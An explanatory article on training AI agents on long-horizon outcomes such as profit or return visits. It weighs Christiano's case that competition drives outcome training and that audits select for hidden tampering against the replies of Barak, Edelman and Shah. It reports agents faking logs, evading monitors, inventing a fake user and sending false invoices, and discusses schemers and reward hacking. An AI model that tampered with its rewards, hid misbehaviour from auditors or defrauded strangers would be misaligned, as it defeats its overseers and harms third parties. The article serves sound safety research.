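# Training AI on long-horizon real-world outcomes

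## What it means to train on real-world outcomes

Training on real-world outcomes means adjusting an AI system according to what happens in the world after it acts. The outcome may be a click, a sale, a programmer keeping a line of code, or a customer returning a month later. Much of the current interest concerns agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that competition will push developers to train agents on their results over long periods. Developers can use quite different methods to produce, say, an agent that runs a business, and the resulting agents may look alike from the outside. Checking Christiano's claim against actual products therefore requires terms that distinguish these methods.

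### One shop, three kinds of training

A language model could act as an agent that runs an online shop, choosing the stock, setting the prices, writing to suppliers and answering customers. A system's policy is the trained rule it uses to pick its next action. Brown (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* that a language model's policy is just its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

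The developer could train the model by imitation, collecting the emails, orders and price lists of good shopkeepers and adjusting the weights until the model produces similar ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that it is hard to get enough good demonstrations of this kind. Profit affects this training only through the developer's choice of whom to copy.

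The developer could instead set exercises, such as matching the stock list to the week's orders or refunding the right amount to the right account. The model would then train by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when a higher score, called the reward, follows them. An episode is one attempt, from the first action to the last reward that counts for it. The reward here is an outcome reward because it depends on the result, whatever the reasoning behind it. It is also a verifiable reward because a program can check it at once. Brown's examples of verifiable rewards are a numerical answer in mathematics, test cases in programming and the final state of a database. He includes handling a refund *well* among his examples of work with no such check. A program can confirm that the money arrived, but not that the customer felt fairly treated.

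The remaining option is to let the agent run the shop for a year and use the year's profit as the reward. Profit is also an outcome reward, but it isn't known until the year ends, and it depends on customers, suppliers and rivals as well as on the agent. The horizon, meaning the time or number of steps between an action and the latest reward that can strengthen or weaken it, is now a year. Horizon is a property of the training, so an agent trained on ten-minute exercises has a horizon of at most ten minutes, even if it later runs a shop for years.

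Suppose four copies of the agent run four similar shops and earn $9,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $13,000. The training program subtracts a baseline, here the average of $11,000, from each result. It then updates the weights to make the actions of the two copies that earned more than the baseline more likely, and those of the other two less likely.

A developer who wants an agent to plan ahead, but doesn't want to wait for results, can use process feedback, which is a judgment of the action or plan itself. For example, an experienced shopkeeper reads the agent's plan to order 400 umbrellas and scores it before any have sold. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, specifies that the judge may look as far ahead as they like, but the score must not use the actual outcome. If a plan makes money in a way the shopkeeper does not understand or would not approve,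 a reward based on profit strengthens it, while process feedback does not.

### Five questions to put to any case

Real systems often mix these methods. Five questions help to place them.

- What does the developer measure? Profit, star ratings and passed tests are all proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. An agent can raise a proxy in a way the developer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The shop's profit goes up, for a while, if the agent stops answering refund requests.
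- Is the environment open? An open environment contains real people, markets or systems that the developer neither built nor can reset. In a simulation the developer can go back to Tuesday morning and try a different price.
- How long after the action does the reward come? The answer may be a second, a session, a month or a year.
- How wide is the range of possible actions? Zhang and colleagues separate text, which leaves the environment as it was, from actions that call tools or change something outside the model. A system that only sorts a product page has a narrow range. One with a browser, an email account and a debit card has a very wide one.
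- Does the result change the model's weights? If it does not, the case is not one of training, however much money is involved.

### Training on profit, prompting for profit, scoring by profit

The most common confusion is over whether a model's weights were trained on the outcome. A model can pursue profit because someone has told it to, without any training on profit. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its written instructions gave it the task of generating profits but did not change its weights. It did not pursue profit very hard. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discount codes to people who asked for them and sold metal cubes for less than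 it had paid.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same tendency in the company's deployed agents, which regularly put pleasing customers above profitability. Neither account proves the cause, and poor memory and weak tools also hurt the office shop's performance. But both are consistent with a model that was trained to be helpful and then prompted to make a profit. Anthropic mentioned RL for business only as a longer-term possibility, and it proposed rewarding "sound business decisions", which could mean feedback on the process as easily as a reward tied to revenue.

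Scoring a model on an outcome is different from prompting it to pursue that outcome or training it on that outcome. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and Andon Labs ranks models by their final bank balance. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so the benchmark prompts for profit and scores by profit, but does not train on it. Brown remarks that "environments and evals are really the same thing". A developer can use the same task, world and scoring rule to measure a model or, by using the scores to update its weights, to train one. A high score on a profit benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on something similar. Even without training on the scores, a developer who tests five finished models and releases the one that earned the most lets profit shape the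 product a little, but far less than thousands of weight updates would.

A score that merely produces an odd ranking in a benchmark can reinforce the wrong behavior when it is used as a training reward. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with real online businesses and compete on profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Training on that score would have strengthened the habit of spending little and selling nothing.

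### Why long horizons are costly

The most obvious drawback of training on real-world outcomes is the delay. If the reward is a year's profit, the developer gets feedback only once a year, and by then the market is likely to have changed and the model is likely to be out of date.

Many actions also share a single reward, and working out which of them deserve credit for it is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this problem for language models and puts a typical agent episode at 10 to 100 or more turns, often with several hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Simple methods give every action in an episode the same credit, so if the episode fails, a wrong call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. A business year is much longer. One run of *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000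 messages and produces a single number at the end. In the four-shop example, if the copy that earned $13,000 overpaid badly for umbrellas in March, the update makes overpaying for umbrellas more likely too. Such errors in credit cancel over enough runs, because the overpaying turns up in poor years as well as good ones, but each run takes another year of trading.

Dividing credit more finely helps somewhat. Zhang counts 56 methods for doing this, published between January 2024 and July 2026. One of the latest, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines credit for the whole episode with comparisons of single steps. It reports higher average success than rival methods on simulated household and shopping tasks, though these are far shorter than a year of running a business.

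The cleanest way to find out whether an action mattered is to return to the same moment and do something else. Nobody can do that in an open environment, and Zhang proves that records alone may then be useless. Suppose the shop happens to cut prices on exactly the days when a rival holds a sale, the agent's records contain nothing about the rival, and takings are the same every day. The cuts may have kept takings from falling on those days, or they may have made no difference then and would have lowered takings on any other day. Both explanations fit the records, so the agent can't even tell from them whether price cuts help or hurt on average.

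Noise adds a further cost, and here it is possible to put figures on it. Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent and wants to know which does better on some yes-or-no outcome. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the base rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give the general form, with the variance of the outcome in place of p(1 − p), and call it a widely adopted rule of thumb. It allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and gives an 80% chance of catching a real one. The 16 is a rounded figure. The formula in Spotify's *sample size*, an explainer from the music-streaming company, has 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² in that place for the same error rates, which comes to 15.7.

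If 40% of customers accept a suggestion on the spot, p(1 − p) is 0.24. To detect a 5-percentage-point increase from the new version, the developer needs 16 × 0.24/0.05², or about 1,540 users per group, and a busy shop could have the answer the same day. If the outcome is instead whether the customer is still active 30 days later, the effect is likely to be smaller, because many other things influence people over a month. If it is 1 point, again from a base of 40%, the developer needs 38,400 users per group, 25 times as many for an effect one-fifth the size, and has to wait the month.

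A large platform can easily find 38,400 users, so its main obstacle is the month-long wait, which is one reason recommendation systems rely on early signals that stand in for lasting satisfaction. A single small business has far too few customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café logs fewer than 10 purchases on most days. At 10 a day, each from a different customer, filling two groups of 1,540 would take about ten months, and filling two groups of 38,400 would take about 21 years. These are not literal training times, because RL adds up many noisy updates rather than waiting for a statistically significant result before each one. But the noise is the same, so RL still needs a lot of data to pick up a small effect.

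Developers often shorten the horizon by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − 0.99), is about 100 steps. Tessler and Mannor (2020) observe in *Reward Tweaking* that RL with neural networks tends to become unstable when this horizon is long. However, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game-playing system that kept improving, with diminishing gains, as its developers extended the horizon from 3 minutes to between 6 and 12. At 0.133 seconds per step, 12 minutes is about 5,400 steps, which is about the number of messages in a simulated year of running a vending business. So a large number of steps doesn't necessarily prevent training from working. But developers can restart a video game at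 will, which they can't do with a year in a real market.

### What would count as movement toward world optimisation

World optimisation means choosing actions for their effects on the outside world, across many kinds of action and over long periods. Many systems do only part of this. Software that learns from a year of sales how to arrange the pictures on a product page has a long horizon, but it can only move pictures. A coding agent may have the use of a whole computer, but if its reward comes from a test ten minutes later, training does not favour any action for its effects next month. The change to look for is one system trained with longer horizons, a wider range of actions and fewer limits, all together.

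The effects of a long episode and a wide range of actions add to each other. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while an agent that learns from one step at a time has no such incentive beyond that step. A longer episode gives the agent an incentive to control more of the world. A wider range of actions gives it more ways to do so, including tampering with whatever produces the reward. Limits such as spending caps, human approval and a defined end to the job remove some of those ways.

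In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the rules forbade unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a run with far fewer limits. The start-up gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and an open-ended instruction to "make as much money as possible". In 72 hours they earned nothing, and most of them were inactive for much of the time. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its service providers blocked it. It then sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided. The models could take a wide range of actions, but the run was short and the goal came from a prompt. If some recipients had paid and a developer had been training the model on revenue, the next update would have made such invoices more likely.

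## The argument that competition leads to outcome training

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, made this argument in 2022. He was replying to an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who expected AI to be most useful on short, well-defined tasks. He returned to the argument in a talk on 26 February 2023, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. In his argument, a company starts out wanting good code by the end of the day. The horizon lengthens later as a side effect of fixing problems, without anyone setting out to build an AI with long-term goals.

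### Judging AI by its results

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines a world in which AI systems write most code, run warehouses and data centres, and make most trades. These systems act quickly and have seen far more data about their work than any human specialist, so few people can judge a particular decision by looking at it. The less people understand, Christiano argues, the more they will do what the AI suggests and see what happens. Someone selecting organisms likewise checks how well each one does and ignores how it makes its decisions.

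Christiano's 2022 example is a company that wants an AI to write software for its business. The company could read the code, ask the AI to explain its choices, and score both without running the code, which is process feedback. Or it could run the code, measure the load on its servers, and see what users say in the first hour, which gives an outcome reward. Christiano expected the second method to produce better software. Running an engineer's code is a very useful test of it, and the test matters more as the engineer's skill surpasses the reviewer's. If he is right, a company that relies on review will ship worse products than a rival that trains on results.

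At this stage the horizon is only an hour, but the reward now depends on logs, server figures and user reports. The model can improve these by writing good code, or by writing code that hides errors, deletes complaints or misleads users. Training strengthens the second approach too whenever it works.

In the talk, Christiano ranks such tricks by severity. A system might flatter its rater, write code that makes the rater's tests misbehave, or create false logs. It might replace the program that engineers use to log in to a server, so that anyone who investigates sees nothing wrong. In the most severe case, AI systems acting together take away people's ability to correct the score. Developers drive part of this escalation by adding deeper checks after a system has fooled the shallow ones.

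An audience member asked why a system would keep moving towards more dangerous tricks. Christiano replied that he did not expect steady escalation. Half-measures get caught and reduce the system's reward, so for the system they are mistakes. He thought a system would make a few of them and then learn either to stop misbehaving or to avoid only the misbehaviour that people are likely to detect. He said it was unclear which.

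In 2022 Christiano put the chance that tampering would become a significant problem at about 40% if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, and he called the figure a wild guess. In the same exchange he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. He has since become much more pessimistic about the wider danger. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that nobody could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than 1%. He now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

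The 2026 figures are not an update of the 40% figure, which was about tampering, not takeover. They also rest on more than this argument. Christiano told Patel he was worried about the speed of progress, weak security at the leading labs, and how hard it would be to slow down. But he did connect the lecture's warning to training. According to Field, the researchers complained that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

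Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and when the project's human maintainer resisted, it invented a fake user to argue its case. The agent was trying to complete a challenge, and the episode is not evidence of what reward had shaped it. But if a developer had rewarded only completion, and the trick had worked, training would have made the agent more likely to invent fake users.

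### How a later penalty lengthens the horizon

Suppose the company learns a month later that its AI's code was deleting complaints, perhaps by calling some customers or noticing that they had stopped coming back. The quickest fix is to give those attempts a low reward and train again. The reward now depends on something that happened a month after the action, so the horizon has grown from an hour to a month, although the company never decided to train on monthly results.

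The penalty makes the tampering that the company caught less likely. A policy can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by tampering only where nobody will notice within the month. A policy that tampers this way has to take account of what auditors will look at weeks from now, even if its task is to write a page of code this afternoon.

Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples without learning the rule behind them. The developer wanted a system that does nothing bad, but trained on whether anybody eventually noticed something bad. If the developer finds worse incidents after a year and trains against those as well, the horizon becomes a year. Repeating this enough times leaves only the failures that people can't correct.

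For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, of which 900 tamper carelessly, 50 tamper only where they will not be caught, and 50 are honest. Each audit looks back over past work and removes half of the remaining careless policies.

| Audits | Careless | Hidden tampering | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

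After five audits, about 28 careless policies are left beside the original 50 hidden tamperers and 50 honest policies. The developer sees great progress, and some of it is real, since the share of policies that are honest is nearly eight times what it was at the start. But the audits have not removed any hidden tamperers, so there are still as many of them as honest policies. Hidden tamperers now make up 64% of the policies that tamper, up from about 5%.

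The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. With 10 hidden tamperers and 90 honest policies, five audits would leave 8% hidden and 70% honest. Hidden tampering takes skill, so it may well be rare in weak models and more common in strong ones. The example also assumes that audits never catch a hidden tamperer. If each audit caught one in ten, the shares after five audits would be about 26% careless, 27% hidden and 46% honest, so even a weak check for hidden tampering would help considerably.

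The largest simplification is that the policies never change. Real training adjusts the weights of one model rather than selecting among finished models, and a penalty may move that model towards honesty or towards concealment. The table cannot show which, and Christiano does not claim to know.

Recent theoretical work supports the part about concealment. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, studies an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor notices that it has broken a safety rule. In the simplest case, let g be the extra reward from breaking the rule, q the chance that the monitor notices, and P the penalty. Breaking the rule pays on average when

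g > qP

Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and is penalised 100 if caught. If a monitor catches 20% of violations, the average penalty is 20, and the agent does better by keeping the rule. If the agent then learns to evade the monitor 95% of the time, the average penalty falls to 5, and the agent does better by breaking the rule. The developer would have to raise the penalty above 200 to reverse this. Baum points out that more training can make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. A better monitor helps, but the agent still has an incentive to evade it. This analysis of incentives shows which behaviour a reward favours, but not how often real training produces that behaviour.

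### Short tasks, and who pays for tampering

Barak and Edelman base their reply on how companies already work. A firm may care about its profits ten years from now, but its leaders ask a programmer for a feature that makes a page load faster or gets more people to click on an advertisement, and then check whether it did. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to be given similar tasks. One system would write code and another would look for bugs, each trained on its own measure. A developer could also finish training a system before deploying it. The system would then arrive like a consultant with thousands of years of experience, and would not keep learning from the firm's results.

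They see little demand for an AI that plans over years, because they think the world is too chaotic for elaborate schemes to beat steady improvement on simple measures. They also point out that chief executives are not the people with the highest IQs, and take this as a sign that raw cognitive ability adds little to long-term planning.

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its main advantage in short, well-scoped decisions, and that a deliberate effort to keep systems narrow could delay the danger for a significant time. But he thought the point about chief executives was weak, because good ones are quite clever even if they are not the cleverest, experience also matters, and companies choose them imperfectly.

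Christiano's main answer was that a system can tamper without a long plan. A system optimizing only to look good today can delete today's error reports, and the firm's own fixes then introduce the longer horizon. Splitting up the work helps, but somebody still has to decide which system is right when the one that writes the code and the one that tests it disagree. Christiano compared this to a person with no software training overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, all of whom care only about how they look that day. He was fairly optimistic, though far from certain, that carefully arranging AI systems to check each other could work, and he wanted research on where it would fail.

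Barak and Edelman's other objection is that a firm whose AI fakes figures is itself harmed by them. They liken this to employing a dishonest worker or keeping shoddy accounts, risks that companies spend a lot of money to avoid. Carbon dioxide emissions are different because nearly all the harm falls on other people. For tampering to spread through the economy, AI systems would have to hide it so well that business leaders did not expect it to hurt their profits. Barak and Edelman doubt that even a very capable system could do this, because people would notice some of the damage and become alarmed.

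Christiano agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly show up in a firm's results. He doubted that this would lead to a real cure, because in many fields a firm can quickly train a capable model out of any problem common enough to hurt profits, and that training may leave hidden tampering behind. He thought firms would probably adopt an easy technical solution if there was one. If there was none, the firms and teams willing to rely on this training would gain on those that were not. A related essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not, but only on assumptions that include companies racing ahead without a pause.

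Who loses money depends on the kind of tampering. If an agent falsifies a shop's takings, the owner loses money and has a strong reason to find out why, so Barak and Edelman's reply works well. It works less well when the agent earns real money at somebody else's expense. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent false invoices to strangers, which would have raised revenue at the strangers' expense if anyone had paid. A firm in that position learns of the problem from complaints, courts or regulators, if at all, and its accounts look fine in the meantime.

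### Many narrow models

Another reply is that the market will favour specialised models. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* predicts that AI companies will do better by taking one well-defined problem at a time, building a good data set for it, and using RL to train a language model until it performs well. The essay's reasons are that training on enough data from a task reliably produces a model that is good at it, that a specialised model should cost less to run, and that a rival cannot easily copy a private data set. It also predicts that such models will pose little risk on their own, since each has limited abilities.

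Commenters on the essay raised two objections. One is that language models seem to lose little or nothing by learning many tasks together. A company with a general model can buy a specialist company, or just its data, and sell one product that does the specialist's task along with all the others. Specialists would then have an advantage only where customers need the smallest and cheapest models. The other is that real work does not divide neatly into specialties. If one company trains a plumbing robot and another trains an electrician robot, neither robot can help a customer who gets an electric shock from the kitchen tap.

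The essay's evidence is also becoming dated. It notes that large gains in olympiad mathematics had not brought dramatic gains in other fields, which was fair before the general-purpose agents of 2026. Its point about tacit knowledge has held up better. Factories and laboratories have unwritten ways of working, and fitting a model to them takes repeated trial and correction on site.

The claim about outcome training could hold even if specialists win, because specialisation limits what a model can do but not which reward its developer can choose. A company with one narrow product may find outcomes easier to train on, because thousands of customers use it for the same thing and the company can count what they do, as the code-editor company Cursor does with its coding models. Christiano could then be right that firms will train on outcomes, but the training would produce many narrow systems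 and no world optimisation.

### How long training episodes will get

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, accepts that training may produce deception but disputes how far the deception will reach. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in June 2026, he said that developers would not run RL on attempts that last a year, though they might do so "over a week or a month at most". He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Google.

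Shah bases his prediction on the length of the horizon. If an AI learns to cheat in week-long episodes, he expects it to learn to do whatever gives a high score at the end of the week. A takeover would require a goal ambitious enough that gaining control of the world is a sensible way to reach it, and Shah thinks such goals need much longer horizons. He does not rule out that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, but he says nobody should predict it by default.

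Shah does not explain in the interview why training would stop at a month, but the problems of delay, credit assignment and noise are a reason to stop there. Christiano himself has given another reason to think developers can do without longer episodes. In 2022, a commenter asked him how an AI trained only on short tasks could understand long-term planning. Christiano pointed out that language models learn by predicting the next word and still have a reasonable grasp of how the world changes over long periods. If a model can learn long-term planning from text, a developer has less need to spend a year teaching it by trial and error.

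On the other side, Alec Harris argued in May 2026, shortly before the interview appeared, that competition will push developers towards ever longer training tasks. In his account, a model trained only to imitate text does not choose words for their consequences, because its training never rewards a word for its effect on what comes later. RL rewards an action for how much it raised the final reward. He therefore expects consequences to influence a model's choices more as developers spend a larger share of computing power on RL, lengthen the tasks, and demand more general problem-solving, possibly with feedback from the real world. Harris thinks imitation still dominates in current models and restrains power-seeking.

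He expects developers to use up this margin, because an AI that is good at bringing about results is good at making money and at improving AI. He describes three ways it could happen:

- The leading lab trains on long tasks in order to speed up its own research.
- The leading lab holds back, and a rival trains on long tasks and overtakes it.
- The leading lab holds back and its models advise the government on how to restrain everyone else. The advice is not good enough, the restrictions are weak, and a third party builds the system anyway.

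As a remedy, he proposes that the leading lab give up some of its lead to build less single-minded systems and use them to help align stronger ones.

Harris explains the motive well. He offers less evidence that training on longer tasks works better than training on many short ones and hoping the skills carry over, and his forecast depends on that claim. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 about long-running models that may act for hours, days or even weeks, but this isn't evidence for the claim, because a model can run for weeks after training on much shorter episodes.

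Christiano's mechanism could also push training past Shah's limit without longer episodes. A developer who keeps every episode to a week may still penalise tampering that an audit finds months later, which extends the horizon past a month.

### Why the horizon does not settle the goal

A longer horizon changes which actions training can reward, but it does not determine which goals the model ends up with. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, describes several goals that would each lead a model to do well in the same training. "Fitness" is a term from biology that means success at surviving selection.

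After training on a year's profit, the shop agent may care about profit itself, or it may care about its score at the end of the episode and make money because that raises the score. It may care only that training strengthens the action it is taking now. It may want the developer to keep using it, even if that means a lower score (Redwood Research calls such an agent an influence-seeker). It may be a schemer, with some unrelated long-term goal, and earn good profits so that nobody changes it. Or it may have no single goal, only a collection of habits that together make money. All of these agents could report the same $13,000, so the developer can't tell from profit alone which one is running the shop.

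One proposed experiment, an "honest test", creates a situation in which the goals favor different actions. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own reward inside a sealed container and observe its response. An agent that cares only about its current score should accept, while an influence-seeker should refuse because accepting might lead the developers to withdraw the model. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that has been through many staged tests may have good reason to doubt it.

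Shah's point about horizons applies most directly to agents that seek a high score in the current episode. An agent whose reward arrives after one short exercise has no time to gain from taking over anything. Redwood Research agrees that the danger depends on how long the agent thinks its episode is, and that it grows if the agent treats its whole working life as a single episode. But week-long episodes could also produce a schemer, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training so that training does not change its goal. In 2022 Christiano gave roughly a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. Long episodes can also produce an agent that cares only about its current action, and methods such as MONA are designed to favour that outcome.

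Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. People can often satisfy them with few resources, different copies do not share a goal, and their misbehaviour is usually visible at first. But when developers train away the visible misbehaviour, they select for agents with more patient motives. Competition makes this problem worse because a developer whose models keep showing signs of misalignment can release them anyway, train against the signs, or fall behind.

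Redwood Research also describes how a developer can use a chain of short-term forecasts to reward long-term results without waiting for them. If a forecaster expects the shop to make $11,000 this year, and raises that to $11,200 after the agent's first week, the agent can receive the $200 difference as its reward that week. Training would stay within Shah's limit, but the agent would still learn to raise the year's profit, or at least the forecast. Redwood Research suggests the technique for work whose quality is hard to check quickly, but warns against making long-term measurements most of an agent's incentive, because an agent that learned to game them could do more damage.

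## Recommendation systems trained on viewing and return visits

A recommendation system chooses which videos, songs or posts to show each person, and learns from whether that person clicks, keeps watching or comes back. Video and music platforms were training these systems long before anyone considered training a language model on a year's profit. The environment is open because the users are real people. Companies have had strong commercial reasons to improve recommendation systems for well over a decade, so these systems are the longest-running test of how far a business will extend the training horizon when doing so is profitable.

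### How a platform ranks a feed

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of a large video recommender. A candidate generator picks a short list of videos from the catalogue. Another model predicts how the person would respond to each candidate, such as how likely they are to click and how long they would then watch. A ranking formula combines the predictions into one score per video and sorts the list. A last step adjusts the order for other aims, such as variety.

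The formula can be a simple weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is the weight the company gives it. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and people who click watch for 2 minutes, while another has a 4% chance and people who click watch for 10 minutes. The first video brings an average of 0.2 minutes of viewing each time it is shown, and the second brings 0.4. With the same predictions, the first video ranks higher if the formula counts only clicks, but lower if it counts only minutes.

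The prediction model is trained to forecast clicks accurately and is not rewarded for causing more of them. Companies push the system toward an outcome by tuning the weights in a hand-built formula applied to those predictions, using automated search to raise whatever measure they have chosen. Wu and colleagues name Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou among the users of such formulas.

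### What reinforcement learning added at YouTube

With RL, a video can also get credit for what the person does later. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate generator at YouTube trained with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, to nominate videos from a catalogue of millions. A recommended video gets no reward if the person does not click it, and a reward based on the person's activity if they do. The algorithm credits each nomination with the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours, so a short clip that leads to an evening of viewing can score higher than a long one after which the person leaves.

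REINFORCE assumes that the policy in training chose the actions in its own data. YouTube's logs came from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders, so the researchers gave each logged action a weight:

weight = π/β

Here π is the chance that the new policy would choose the video, and β is the chance that the logged policies would. If the logged policies chose a video 1% of the time and the new policy would choose it 3% of the time, each logged case of that choice counts three times.

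In a small simulation in the paper, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner trained without the weights partly copies the old policy, showing the best item less than 5% of the time and earning an average of 5.5 points. With the weights, it learns to show the best item every time and earns 10.

The weights can become very large for videos the old policies almost never chose, so a single case where such a video happened to do well can dominate an update. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weight at about 20. When they tried a cap of about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They also changed the standard correction because YouTube shows a whole page of videos, and the standard version keeps raising the probability of the best video until it crowds out the rest. Their "top-K" version multiplies the update by K(1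 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos sampled and π is the probability that the policy picks the video. With K at 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy hardly ever picks and about 0.6 for one it picks a fifth of the time, so other good videos get a share of the probability.

In live tests, the standard correction did not significantly change viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The top-K version then raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so these gains cannot be added together. They also do not show the benefit of the longer horizon, since both systems in each test used the same reward.

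Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing YouTube's tuned ranking formula with a small neural network trained by RL on the past few days of users' activity. The gains were small in percentage terms but applied to a very large amount of viewing. The first version raised a measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%), and a better model of how people scan a page added 0.66% over that version.

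One of their tests also shows that measuring satisfaction on a single page can mislead. The network compares the future value of a click with that of leaving the page, since people who leave often return through another part of YouTube. When the researchers set the value of leaving to zero, the page's own contribution to satisfaction rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46%.

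Both systems use online RL, in which a model is updated repeatedly on new data from a product in use. Chen and colleagues trained on events less than a day old.

### From clicks to satisfaction

YouTube changed what it measured several times and gave a business reason each time. Until 2012, it suggested videos based on clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television show based on how many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Relying on clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click through several videos of fans talking about it before finding any footage of tennis.

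YouTube therefore switched to viewing time, and views immediately dropped 20%. YouTube later explained that it accepted the loss because giving viewers more value was more important. The company also saw plenty of room to grow, noting in its announcement that its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month but that the average household still watched several hours of television a day. More viewing also meant more revenue for video creators. The new measure included videos watched after the suggested one, so the horizon grew from a click to a session.

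Viewing time was also a flawed measure, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube responded with surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model trained on the answers predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. In Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, a YouTube representative describes the aim as long-term satisfaction, "so viewers keep coming back".

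This history fits part of Christiano's argument, because the company fixed the faults of one measure by adopting another, and the new measures tended to track later outcomes. But with the surveys, the company also began measuring people's judgments instead of waiting longer to observe their behaviour.

YouTube also overrides the measure. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes such videos, which it finds using classifiers trained with the help of human evaluators. It also has a financial reason to demote them, because advertisers often refuse to appear beside them. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, which suggests that the system had been recommending videos that reduced viewing time in the longer run.

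### Stand-ins for months of use

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) states that sustained use of a platform typically drives more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. Yet *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common practice of predicting whether someone will briefly engage with each item, then showing the one with the highest predicted chance.

Delay and noise make it hard to train recommendation systems on long-term outcomes, and Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe other obstacles from their work at Spotify. They compare measuring the effect of one recommendation on months of listening to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. If a listener becomes devoted to a podcast, it is unclear whether the first recommendation, later reminders or an earlier playlist was responsible. Different teams also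 run the home page, the search page and the playlists, and each team improves its own immediate results. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that in industry, where most customers already stay, detecting an improvement takes a very large sample.

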